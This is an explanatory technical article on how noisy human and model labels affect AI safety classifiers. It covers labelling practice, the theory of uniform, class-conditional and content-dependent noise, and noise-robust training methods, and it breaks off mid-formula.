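# Whether training techniques can compensate for noisy human labels in safety classifiers

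## How safety classifiers get their labels, and how the labels go wrong

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether a piece of content breaks a stated content policy. Social networks run safety classifiers on posts and images. Companies that offer chatbots run them on users' messages and the chatbot's answers, where they are called guard models. Developers train these classifiers on examples labeled "harmful" or "harmless" and rarely write rules for detecting violations by hand. The labels usually come from paid raters, and increasingly from language models, and some of them are wrong. Label noise is the difference between the labels in a dataset and the labels that a careful application of the policy would give. The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong.

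Wrong labels make a safety classifier less accurate. A team with a fixed budget can try to recover the lost accuracy by fine-tuning a larger model, using a training method that tolerates label errors, or making better use of the votes its raters have already cast. It can also spend the money on the labels themselves, through more raters, better raters or clearer instructions. Which option helps most depends heavily on how the labels came to be wrong, and people use the word "noise" for several rather different kinds of error.

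### From a labelled example to a decision

Some safety classifiers receive only the user's prompt, while others also receive the chatbot's answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) ran about 6,000 prompts through seven language models and fine-tuned five classifiers to detect harmful answers. When they withheld the answer at test time, more than half of what each classifier flagged was harmless. When they included it, that share fell to between 25% and 42%.

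A safety classifier outputs a score, which the operator compares with a threshold. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's 2022 moderation model, which gave a separate score for each of eight categories, including self-harm and hateful threats. Many guard models are language models that output a verdict such as "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as the score.

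Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a large body of general text. The developers give it a labelled example, take the probability p it assigns to the recorded label, and compute a loss, commonly the cross-entropy −log p. They then shift the model's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeat with the next example. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned on 29,710 labelled pairs of prompt and answer, and held out another 5,236 to choose the threshold.

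The training loss is calculated the same way whether a label is right or wrong. Suppose the model gives a threatening message a 99% probability of being harmful. If the recorded label is "harmful", training barely changes the model's score. If a rater mistakenly marked the message "harmless", the push on the score is 99 times as strong and in the wrong direction. When a model already has the right answers, the mislabelled examples therefore produce the largest updates.

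### From a policy to a label

Markov and colleagues' 2022 account of labelling at OpenAI still describes the usual process fairly well. Someone writes a policy, divides it into categories, and rules on difficult cases. For example, a slur that a journalist quotes in order to comment on it does not count as hateful content. Raters then label content using instructions and examples based on the policy. In regular calibration sessions, the team reviews items on which raters and in-house auditors disagree, and revises the instructions accordingly. Markov and colleagues warn that when instructions remain imprecise, raters fall back on their own judgement and the labels become inconsistent.

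Recruitment rules also filter who does the labelling. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) hired 34 people on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. They admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Six language models labelled the same posts using the same written definitions. On Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, the best sets of human votes averaged 0.62 and the best combinations of models averaged 0.70. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, but labellers can agree and still be wrong.

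When an item has several votes, teams usually keep the majority label and discard the rest. Wang and colleagues labeled nearly 100,000 posts this way, using votes from their three best models. Other teams let a single model label everything once it has passed a check against human labels. Mishra and colleagues had two people label 1,050 pairs. Their judge model agreed with the first person on 95.4% of the pairs, and the two people agreed with each other on 92.6%.

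### Slips, disagreement and borrowed labels

The simplest labeling error is a slip, where the policy is clear but the rater misses something or presses the wrong key. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) found a likely case in the safety dataset JailJudge, where an answer recommending cinnamon and raw eggs to treat diabetes is labeled "safe". They judged the answer by the rules of MLCommons, an industry consortium, so the label is not a slip if the original raters worked under looser rules. Several teams have counted such errors by auditing whole datasets.

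Disagreement between raters is harder to call an error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations with safety ratings from 123 people each. The raters' task was to judge the chatbot's response. The researchers fitted a small set of readable rules to each rater's votes and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had misread the task and called a conversation unsafe whenever the user was hostile, however well the chatbot had responded. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing outright. The experts called those responses safe, but the raters' objection was reasonable because the policy did not settle whether changing the subject is good enough.

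Oesterling and colleagues also distinguish disagreements about values, in which groups weigh the same harm differently even when they understand the instructions. They concede that the line between a vague policy and a clash of values is blurry, since making the wording precise often means taking a side. Still, the remedies differ. Raters who misread the task need better training, a vague policy needs clearer wording, and a clash of values requires a decision about whose judgement should count. A majority vote treats all three alike, which is one reason some researchers model each rater separately.

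Some labels are correct, but for a different question. Half of the prompts that Mishra and colleagues collected were labeled "malicious" in their source datasets. Some of those datasets used the word for requests for something harmful, and others used it for prompt injections, which are text that tries to override a system's instructions. The prompt labels matched the labels for the seven models' answers on 50.46% of prompt-answer pairs. At least 93% of the answers to "malicious" prompts were safe. Reusing the prompt labels to train a classifier of answers would therefore introduce a noise rate of about one half, even if no rater had made a mistake.

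BeaverTails, one of the most widely used safety datasets, has all three kinds of problem and is unusually well documented. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 333,963 judgements on about 100,000 pairs of a question and a chatbot's answer, with an average of 3.34 different raters judging each pair. Raters labelled the pair as a whole, not the question alone. A pair counts as safe if it carries no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and the instructions state that a good answer can remove the risk of a dangerous question. So a question about how to rob a shop, followed by a refusal and a word about the law, is a safe pair.

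This design is sensible for training a guard model that reads answers, but a classifier of prompts has to take its labels from those answers. The dataset has about six different answers for every question, so the same prompt can appear several times with opposite labels, and no classifier that receives only the prompt can match them all. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) nonetheless transferred the labels to prompts in *HoloAegis* to test a guard model category by category, and they treated the transfer as a separate source of noise. A difference in policy may also explain some of the poor results of guard models on BeaverTails. Suleymanov and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, matched the labels on only half of a 180-item sample. But WildGuard, another guard model, matched 80% of the same labels, so policy can hardly be the whole explanation.

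In the first two weeks of the BeaverTails project, the researchers rejected every batch that the labelling company delivered. Raters and researchers disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer is harmful for that reason alone, and about how a chatbot should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers then replaced the single judgement with a series of yes-or-no questions about the 14 categories. Over two months, agreement between the raters' work and the researchers' own judgement rose from 60–70% to around 90%. The raters worked under the same contract throughout. The main change was to the question, though there was also a good deal of practice and discussion. In the finished dataset, the raters agreed with one another on 81.68% of safety labels.

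### What a majority vote repairs

Take three raters who are each right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Two extra votes per item have cut the noise rate from 20% to 10.4%. With five such raters it would be 5.8%.

Suppose instead that the raters share a misreading, like the people in DICES who judged the user instead of the chatbot, and all mislabel the same 20% of items. The majority is then right 80% of the time, the same as one rater, and further votes add cost without improving accuracy. Worse, these raters agree on every item, so the dataset would look perfect if judged by their agreement.

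Real raters fall somewhere in between. If three raters all misread the same 10% of items and make independent errors on the rest, and each is right on 80% of items overall, their majority vote is right on 86.9%. Adding more raters who misread those same items cannot raise that above 90%.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of rater accuracy from the 82% agreement in BeaverTails. Two independent raters who are each right with probability p agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their probability of agreement is p² + (1 − p)². If the published 81.68% is agreement between pairs of raters, p is about 0.90, and the majority of three would be right about 97% of the time. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that raters make errors independently. Ji and colleagues note that their raters had similar cultural backgrounds, and all of the raters trained on the same guidelines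 through the same company.

Hiring experts does not remove the difficulty either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether a chatbot's answers were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to their differing professional frameworks. Researchers use "clean labels" to mean labels from a more reliable source than the noisy ones, typically experts or a second, more careful judgement of disputed items (adjudication), but these labels can still be wrong.

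### Three mathematical kinds of noise

Theorists classify label noise by what the chance of an error depends on, not by its cause. Here x is the content, y is the label it should have, and ỹ is the label in the dataset. Noise is uniform when every item has the same chance ε of a wrong label, regardless of x and y. A rater who occasionally hits the wrong key produces roughly this kind of noise.

Class-conditional noise has one error rate for each true class. For example, raters who skim long conversations might label 20% of the harmful ones as harmless but only 2% of the harmless ones as harmful. Under this model, every harmful conversation is equally likely to be mislabelled. Differences in strictness between raters can produce labels that look similar. Two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs for Mishra and colleagues, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103.

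With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a labeling error depends on the content. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes this as P(ỹ | x, y), the probability of the noisy label ỹ given the content x and the true label y. Raters often mislabel sarcasm, or a word that is an insult in one dialect and a greeting in another, but rarely mislabel plainly harmless text such as a recipe. The BeaverTails instructions warn raters that slang is not necessarily foul language, presumably because some raters had been flagging it as such.

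*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) calls class-dependent and instance-dependent label noise more realistic than uniform noise, and for safety data that seems right. A vague policy produces errors on the items it is vague about. Borrowed labels are an extreme case, since they are predictably wrong on one recognisable type of item, such as malicious prompts that were politely refused. A classifier can learn such a pattern as easily as it learns the policy. Uniform noise has no such pattern, but it does a distinct kind of damage when harmful content is rare.

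### Rare harm, and the scores that hide it

Suppose 5% of 10,000 items are harmful, and someone flips 5% of all labels at random.

| | Labelled "harmful" | Labelled "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 harmful items | 475 | 25 |
| 9,500 harmless items | 475 | 9,025 |

If 5% of items are harmful and 5% of the labels in each class are flipped, half of the items labeled "harmful" are actually harmless, even though 95% of all labels are correct. Fewer than three in a thousand "harmless" labels are wrong. The error rates differ because there are nineteen times as many harmless items as harmful ones, so the same flip rate produces nineteen times as many false "harmful" labels as false "harmless" ones. Whenever the flip rate equals the share of harmful items, there are as many false "harmful" labels as true ones.

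Accuracy is a poor guide in this situation. Somebody who marked all 10,000 items "harmless" without reading them would also be right 95% of the time. F1 is stricter. It combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of harmful items caught, in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The flipped labels have a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.95, so their F1 is 0.66. The person who flagged nothing caught no harm and has an F1 of 0. Markov and colleagues stopped using plain agreement in their audits for this reason. For each category, they drew ten items that raters had marked as violations and ten that the model had scored above 50%, had auditors judge them, and computed F1.

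AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It needs no threshold, so it is useful for comparing models. But it does not depend on how rare harm is, so it can make a classifier look better than it is. Treating the flipped labels as scores of 0 and 1, and counting ties as half, gives an AUC of 0.95 even though half of the flags are false.

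Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The two people in Mishra and colleagues' study agreed on 92.6% of items, but because both called most items harmless, they would have agreed on about 78% by chance, so kappa is 0.66. In BeaverTails, where 55% of labels are "unsafe", chance agreement is only about 51%. Its raw agreement of 81.68% therefore gives a kappa of roughly 0.63, again assuming that the figure refers to pairs of raters. The two datasets differ by about eleven points in raw agreement but have nearly the same kappa. The flipped labels in the table also have a kappa of 0.63 against the truth, so a value in that range doesn't prove that the "harmful" labels can be trusted.

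A 5% rate of harmful content is high for real traffic. Only 0.04% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled from OpenAI's users involved self-harm. At that rate, flipping one label in a thousand would make seven in ten of the "harmful" labels false. In a dataset with the same share of harmful items as BeaverTails, flipping one label in twenty would make only about 4% of them false. Developers therefore have a reason besides saving money to look for likely violations before paying for labels. OpenAI's selection procedure found up to 22 times more violations than random sampling. However, part of that procedure picked the items the current model was least certain about, and raters probably make the most mistakes and disagree most on those items.

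## What can and cannot be recovered from noisy labels in theory

Even with unlimited noisy labels and a model large enough to learn any pattern in them, a safety classifier will still make some errors. How many depends on the kind of noise. Under uniform noise, the classifier can become as good as one trained on clean labels, but a modest amount of noise that depends on the content can leave it permanently worse.

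For a type of content x, let p be the probability that a careful application of the policy gives the label "harmful", and let q be the probability that the label in the dataset is "harmful". p can be strictly between 0 and 1 because careful experts disagree about some content. With enough data, cross-entropy training leads a flexible model to output q, since the average loss is lowest when the score for each type of content equals the share of "harmful" labels on it. But the operator wants p. If a missed violation and a false alarm are equally bad, the best decision is to flag content whenever p is above ½.

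### Uniform noise costs data

Under uniform noise at rate r, there are two ways to get a "harmful" label in the dataset. Either the right label is "harmful" and it survives, or the right label is "harmless" and an error flips it:

q = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − 2r)p

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½). So as long as r is below ½, noise moves probabilities towards ½, but q is still above ½ exactly when p is. At 20% noise, for example, a p of 0.9 becomes a q of 0.74, and a p of 0.1 becomes a q of 0.26.

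This holds even when harm is rare. In the earlier example, random flips made half of the "harmful" labels false, but those false labels are spread across recipes, football results and all other harmless content. Any recognisable type of harmless content is still labelled "harmless" 95% of the time, so a model can learn the right decisions given enough examples.

The same algebra applies to error rates. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents a result that Angluin and Laird published in 1988: at noise rate r, a classifier with true error e disagrees with the noisy labels on a share r + (1 − 2r)e of items. The classifier with the fewest disagreements therefore also has the fewest true errors. But noise shrinks the differences between classifiers. True errors of 5% and 10% become disagreement rates of 23% and 26% at 20% noise, and 41% and 42%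 at 40% noise. Random fluctuation in a measured rate falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller gap takes about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

The formal theorem considers a learner who chooses among N candidate classifiers, one of them perfect. The candidate with the fewest disagreements has a true error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of noisy examples m satisfies

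m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2r)²)

The proof relies on a gap in expected disagreement with the noisy labels. The rate for a bad candidate, with true error of at least ε, is at least ε(1 − 2r) higher than the rate for the perfect one. If every measured rate is within half that gap of its expected value, no bad candidate can have the lowest measured rate, and a standard inequality for averages gives the number of examples that makes this likely. For 1,000 candidates, a target error of 5% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 8,500 examples when noise is negligible, 23,500 at 20% noise and 212,000 at 40%. With infinitely many candidates, as for a neural network, a measure of the model's capacity replaces ln N, but the noise factor stays the same.

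These numbers are sufficient but may be more than necessary. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) derives a lower bound for every learning algorithm in which the amount of data needed grows only as 1/(1 − 2r), a factor of 1.7 at 20% noise and 5 at 40%. The paper uses this bound to recommend buying labels first from the source with the most (1 − 2r) per dollar. By that rule, labels with 40% noise are worth buying only if they cost less than a fifth as much as clean ones. This limit is lenient, since the squared factor, 1/(1 − 2r)², would lower it to one twenty-fifth.

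The squared factor also implies that, if the noise is uniform and fresh content is plentiful, labelling more items is better than labelling the same items again. Suppose a team can collect 30,000 votes from raters who err at random 20% of the time. With one vote on each of 30,000 items, the dataset is equivalent to about 30,000 × 0.6² = 10,800 clean labels. With three votes on each of 10,000 items, the majority label has 10.4% noise, and the dataset is equivalent to only about 6,300 clean labels. However, harmful content is often scarce, and repeated votes have another use when the noise is not uniform.

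The theorem assumes that the learner can find the candidate with the fewest disagreements with the labels, which Diochnos shows is computationally hard even for some very simple rules. Developers minimise a smoother loss instead, but this can fail. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) describes a 2008 result by Long and Servedio in which linear classifiers trained with a convex loss end up close to random guessing under uniform noise. A large network can also memorise the wrong labels. Noise-resistant losses are mostly attempts to avoid these failures.

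The other qualification is that uniform noise changes the correct cut-off unless it is ½. In general, p is above a cut-off t exactly when q is above t + r(1 − 2t). If an operator wants to flag anything with more than a 20% chance of being harmful, and the noise rate is also 20%, the right cut-off on the classifier's score is 0.32. If the operator leaves it at 0.20, the classifier flags nearly everything, because q never falls below 0.20. Correcting the cut-off requires an estimate of r. The operator can get one from the data if every item has a definite right answer that the model can learn, because the lowest achievable rate of disagreement with the labels is then r.

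### Class-conditional noise moves the threshold

Now let raters miss a share a of harmful items and wrongly flag a share b of harmless ones. Then

q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

If a + b is below 1, q still rises with p, so sorting content by q gives the same order as sorting it by p. But the cut-off at p = ½ moves to q = (1 − a + b)/2. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives this corrected cut-off. If raters flag 2% of harmless items and miss 30% of harmful ones, q = 0.02 + 0.68p and the right cut-off is 0.36. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the true labels only in its probability cut-off.

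An operator who keeps the cut-off at 0.5 in effect flags only content with p above 0.71. A post with p = 0.6 scores 0.43 and stays up. Blatant violations score 0.70, so they are still flagged. But if raters miss 60% of harmful items, no score exceeds 0.40, and a cut-off of 0.5 flags nothing, even if the classifier ranks content perfectly. The right cut-off would then be 0.21.

The problem doesn't show up in AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing p with q doesn't change that order, so the useless classifier in the last example has the same AUC as the best possible one. Tuning the cut-off for accuracy on held-out data doesn't help either if the held-out labels have the same noise, because 0.5 is the best cut-off for reproducing those labels.

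AUC remains useful for choosing between models. Menon and colleagues prove in the 2015 paper that the AUC measured on class-conditional noisy labels is a linear function of the true AUC, so the better model still scores higher on average. The measured value is closer to 0.5 than the true one. In the example with 30% missed and 2% wrongly flagged, with half of the content harmful, a true AUC of 0.95 would be measured as 0.83. Balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, behaves in the same way, and it is essentially the only measure that a developer can optimise on noisy labels without knowing anything about the noise rates or the true share of harmful content. An operator with a different objective needs estimates of a and b, and can then move the cut-off or correct the loss during training.

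Estimating a and b from the noisy labels alone requires an assumption. If some content is certainly harmful and some certainly harmless, the highest q is 1 − a and the lowest is b, so if q ranges from 0.02 to 0.70, a is 0.30 and b is 0.02. But if even the worst content in the dataset had p = 0.9, the highest q would be lower and we would overestimate a. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering the two true classes when the noise rates are unknown. For any noisy dataset, exactly one solution meets these conditions, the one that attributes as much as possible to noise. Most content policies have some blatant violations and plenty of plainly harmless content, so this assumption seems reasonable for safety data. The assumption that raters miss every harmful item with the same probability is much harder to accept.

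### Noise that depends on the content

When the error rates vary with the content, a and b become functions a(x) and b(x), but the formula for q is otherwise the same. The 2016 paper by Menon and colleagues first covers a mild case, in which harmful and harmless labels on the same type of content have the same error rate, always below one half. A threshold of ½ then still gives the same decisions as it would with clean labels, for the same reason as under uniform noise.

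Noisy labels can change how a classifier ranks posts even when it still flags the right ones. Suppose one post has a probability p = 0.9 of being harmful and raters err on it 40% of the time, while another has p = 0.7 and raters err on it 5% of the time. The probabilities q that raters label them harmful are 0.58 and 0.68, so a classifier that learns q flags both posts but ranks the first one lower, although it is more likely to be harmful. Menon and colleagues show that the ranking survives if, roughly, errors are most common on borderline content and become rarer as cases get clearer. This condition fits hard judgements fairly well, but it fails for a slur that most raters have never heard of, because they often mislabel a post that is clearly a violation to anyone who knows the word.

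Even a hostile rater can do only limited damage in some settings. Diochnos considers an adversary who gets a chance to change each label with a fixed probability below one half, and can choose whether to take it. If a perfect classifier exists, picking the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels needs no more examples than it would under random flips. An adversary who can also rewrite the content is far more dangerous, because no learner aiming for an error below ε can then tolerate corruption of a share ε/(1 + ε) or more of the examples. For a target error of 5%, that threshold is 4.8%.

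The serious trouble with ordinary raters begins when most of them are wrong about some type of content. A developer can estimate q(x), but that is one known quantity and there are three unknowns: p(x), a(x) and b(x). Suppose the labels on some type of content are "harmful" 40% of the time. Here are three ways to get there:

| Experts' probability of "harmful" | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Share labelled "harmful" | Best decision |
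|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 56% | 4% | 0.40 | Flag |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0.40 | Leave up |
| 0.1 | 6% | 34% | 0.40 | Leave up |

With one label per item, these cases produce identical data. Lowering the cut-off to 0.36 would correct the decision in the top row but make it wrong in the other two. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) states more generally that, without some constraint, nobody can identify error rates that vary with the content. One published constraint is that each item's errors are a blend of a few fixed patterns.

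A weaker assumption, common in recent theory, is that a(x) + b(x) is below 1 for all content. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) explains this as requiring labels to be informative about each type of content and not just right on average. All three rows of the table meet the condition. In the top row, raters are much more likely to flag a harmful item than a harmless one, but most of their labels are wrong. Somebody who knew the two error rates could use these labels to calculate p = (0.40 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.56 − 0.04) = 0.9, but the labels are not enough without the rates.

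### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much the noisy labels reveal about the right decision on each type of content. They call this measure relative signal strength. With two classes it is

M(x) = max{ (q − ½)/(p − ½), 0 }

The numerator measures how far the noisy labels are from an even split, and the denominator measures the same for careful judgement. Under uniform noise, M is 1 − 2r everywhere, for example 0.6 at 20% noise. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, M is 0.5. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, p and q are on opposite sides of ½, so M is 0. If p is exactly ½, both decisions are equally good, and Zhu and colleagues set M to infinity.

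Now suppose M is above some level κ on all but a share ε of the traffic. Zhu and colleagues bound the excess error, meaning the error beyond what the best possible classifier would make. For any method that uses only n noisy labels, there is a problem of this kind on which the expected excess error is at least

ε/2 + c/(κ√n)

where c is a constant. For training that simply ignores the noise and minimises disagreements, the excess error is at most ε plus a term of order √(V/n)/κ, where V measures the capacity of the model and logarithmic factors are left out. This upper bound requires the model to be able to represent the best classifier for the noisy labels. In both bounds the second term vanishes as data accumulates and the first stays. The permanent terms differ by a factor of two, so in the worst case no clever use of the same labels can do much better than ignoring the noise.

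The lower bound follows from a case where the whole share ε falls on one type of content that raters always label "harmless". The right label could be "harmful" or "harmless", and the dataset would be the same either way. Any rule is therefore wrong about this content at least half the time under one of the two possibilities, which gives an error rate of at least ε/2. Training that ignores the noise follows the raters, so this content adds ε to its error rate if the right label is "harmful" and nothing if it is "harmless".

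For a less extreme case, suppose that 8% of traffic consists of coded insults, which experts would each label "harmful" with probability 0.9 and raters with probability 0.4. The best possible classifier flags all of these posts and is wrong about 10% of them. A classifier that has learned the raters' view perfectly leaves them all up and is wrong about 90%. That 80-point difference on 8% of traffic adds 6.4 points to the overall error, and more data from the same raters would not reduce it. The bounds for ε = 0.08 put the worst case between 4 and 8 points. If the experts' probability were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the extra error would be only 1.6 points, because a mistake on content that divides experts adds less error by this measure.

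A dataset's overall noise rate is therefore a poor guide to what can be recovered. Given enough data, uniform noise of 20% does not reduce accuracy, while errors on only 8% of labels could reduce it by 8 points if they all fall on one type of content. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if every item has a definite right answer, noise does no lasting harm as long as the right label remains the most likely one on every type of content. In a ten-class photograph dataset where 40% of the human labels were wrong, they estimated that the most likely noisy label was wrong for at most 4% of images. With ten classes, though, the errors can be spread over nine wrong labels, so the right label can remain the most likely even when more than half of the labels are wrong. For a two-class safety classifier, this condition fails as soon as more than half of the labels on some type of clear-cut content are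 wrong. Reusing prompt labels for answers, as in the data of Mishra and colleagues, comes close to the worst case because nearly all of the errors fall on malicious prompts.

### Information from outside the labels

The lower bound is a worst-case result: for every method, there is some problem on which its error is at least ε/2, though its error on a particular dataset may be lower. The bound also covers only learners that have no information except the noisy labels and make no further assumptions. In the proof, no learner can use the data to distinguish the two possible worlds. Extra information or an assumption that distinguishes them could allow a lower error, and developers of safety classifiers often have one or the other.

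A few clean labels are the most direct example. In a random sample of 100 posts, about eight would be coded insults, and experts would mark about seven of those as harmful. A developer who noticed what those seven had in common would know which way to correct the classifier. Van Rooyen and Williamson describe a more systematic procedure. The developer lists possible noise patterns, trains a classifier for each, and keeps the one that does best on a small "gold standard" sample. Their theory doesn't cover errors that depend on the content, and the list of possible patterns for those errors could be very long.

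Knowledge from pretraining may also help. A language model pretrained on many discussions of coded insults may score them as harmful before it is trained on any labels. But fine-tuning a flexible model on enough labels moves its scores towards q, including on the 8% where q is misleading. If pretrained features only make the raters' view easier to learn, they reduce the part of the error that depends on n but leave the 6.4 points unchanged. Getting below that limit requires a training method that keeps the model's scores partly based on its pretraining, or a classifier too simple to reproduce the raters' mistake.

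The written policy is another source of information that the theorem leaves out. A model that applies the policy directly to a post estimates p without using the raters' labels. This should work best when the policy is clear and the raters misread it. If the policy is vague, there may be no settled p to estimate.

Finally, a developer can keep each rater's vote and record who cast it. *InstanT* (2023) has a theorem that three informative noisy labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates at a given example. If three raters vote independently on each item in the table of three cases, all three vote "harmful" on 7.7% of items in the top row, 40% in the middle row and 11.8% in the bottom row, so the extra votes distinguish cases that looked identical with one vote. The developer still has to assume that raters flag harmful items more often than harmless ones, because the votes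 alone separate the items into two groups without showing which group is harmful. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) proposes a related remedy, a confidence score for each label, but raters who have misread the policy may still be quite confident.

The weak point is the assumption that raters make errors independently. If three raters share the same misreading and always vote alike, they vote unanimously for "harmful" on 40% of items in the top row, just as they do in the middle row, where no rater has made a mistake.

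## Noise-resistant losses, sample selection and regularisation

A network large enough to learn a subtle policy is usually also large enough to memorise every wrong label in its training data, and a safety classifier that memorises them performs worse on new content. Researchers have developed many training methods, none requiring new labels, that are meant to make the network learn what the labels have in common and ignore stray errors. These methods help a good deal when the errors are random, but very little when the errors follow a pattern in the text.

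### Why networks learn stray errors last

Suppose 100 messages make the same kind of threat, and raters accidentally marked 20 of them "harmless". Let s be the probability the model gives to "harmful". In cross-entropy training, each "harmful" label pushes s up with strength 1 − s, and each "harmless" label pushes it down with strength s. At s = 0.5, the 80 correct labels push up with a total strength of 40, and the 20 wrong ones push down with a total of 10. As long as the network treats the messages alike, training raises s for all 100, including the mislabelled ones, until the pushes balance at s = 0.8.

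To reduce the loss further, the network has to find details that set the 20 apart from the 80, such as a name or a typing error. Each detail helps with only about one label, and the network learns them slowly. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes both phases, early learning and later memorisation, and proves that they occur even in simple linear models. Between the two phases, wrong labels are easy to spot by their higher loss. At s = 0.8, a threat labelled "harmless" has a loss of 1.61, while one labelled "harmful" has a loss of 0.22.

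Experts would mark about 90 of every 100 coded insults from the previous section as harmful, but raters mark only 40. At s = 0.5, the 40 "harmful" labels push s up with a total of 20, and the 60 "harmless" labels push it down with a total of 30. The network therefore first learns that coded insults are harmless, so the "harmful" labels have the highest loss, even though nearly all of them are right. With the error rates from the earlier table, a method that discarded those 40 labels would raise the noise rate in this group from 51% to 84%.

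### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model starts memorising labels. The developer holds out some labelled examples, measures accuracy on them at intervals, and keeps the version of the model that scores best. The held-out labels can be noisy too, since uniform noise doesn't change which version scores best on average.

*Tackling Noisy Labels with Network Parameter Additive Decomposition* (2024) points out that early stopping is limited because the network memorises some wrong labels even in the early phase, so the best stopping point is a compromise. The early-learning paper tries to avoid this compromise by adding a term to the loss that ties the model to target probabilities estimated from its own outputs, which lets it keep learning from the correct labels. Neither approach helps with coded insults, because the held-out labels contain the same mistake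 as the training labels and the model that reproduces it scores best.

### Loss correction with a noise matrix

A developer who knows how often raters make each kind of error can build those rates into the loss. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to do this. Both use a noise matrix, which lists the probability that an item of each true class receives each label. For a two-class safety classifier, the matrix depends only on the rate at which raters miss harmful items (a in the previous section) and the rate at which they wrongly flag harmless ones (b).

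Forward correction uses the earlier formula, b + (1 − a − b)s, to convert the model's score s into the predicted probability that a rater would label the item "harmful". The loss then compares this prediction with the recorded label. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.02, the prediction never exceeds 0.70, so a "harmless" label adds at most −log 0.30 ≈ 1.2 to the loss, while the ordinary loss has no upper limit.

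Backward correction reweights the loss instead. At the same error rates, the corrected loss for an example labelled "harmful" is 1.44 times the ordinary loss for "harmful" minus 0.44 times the ordinary loss for "harmless". Averaged over the raters' errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. However, the weights grow without limit as a + b approaches 1, and forward correction usually did better in the experiments.

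With unlimited data, both corrections produce the same model as clean labels would, provided the error rates depend only on the class. Both need those rates, which Patrini and colleagues estimate from the most confident scores of a network trained without correction. As explained earlier, this works only if every class has some clear-cut examples.

In one test, 40% of the labels in one class of film reviews and 5% in the other were flipped, much as raters might miss many violations but wrongly flag few harmless posts. A simple text classifier scored 86.7% with clean labels and 58.1% with the noisy ones. Forward correction raised this to 80.9% with the true flip rates and 73.0% with estimated ones. In theory, lowering the uncorrected classifier's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.325 should repair the same damage, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

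The gain was much smaller on real labelling errors. Patrini and colleagues trained a network on a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels, and forward correction raised its accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, even though they had measured the noise matrix against clean labels. Training on 50,000 clean photographs alone gave 75.2%. Fine-tuning the corrected network on those clean photographs gave 80.4%, so the photographs with unreliable labels still helped.

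Using a badly estimated noise transition matrix can be worse than using none. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) changed 45% of the labels in each class of a ten-class photograph dataset to one neighbouring class. Ordinary training ended at 49.5% accuracy, while forward correction with an estimated matrix ended at 6.6%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Presumably the estimated matrix often had the wrong class in place of the correct one.

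Forward correction doesn't prevent memorisation either. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) notes that a network with enough capacity minimises the corrected loss by giving every recorded label a probability of 1, just as it would without the correction.

### Generalised cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu's own method requires no estimate of the error rates. Let u be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The generalised cross-entropy loss is

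(1 − u^γ) / γ

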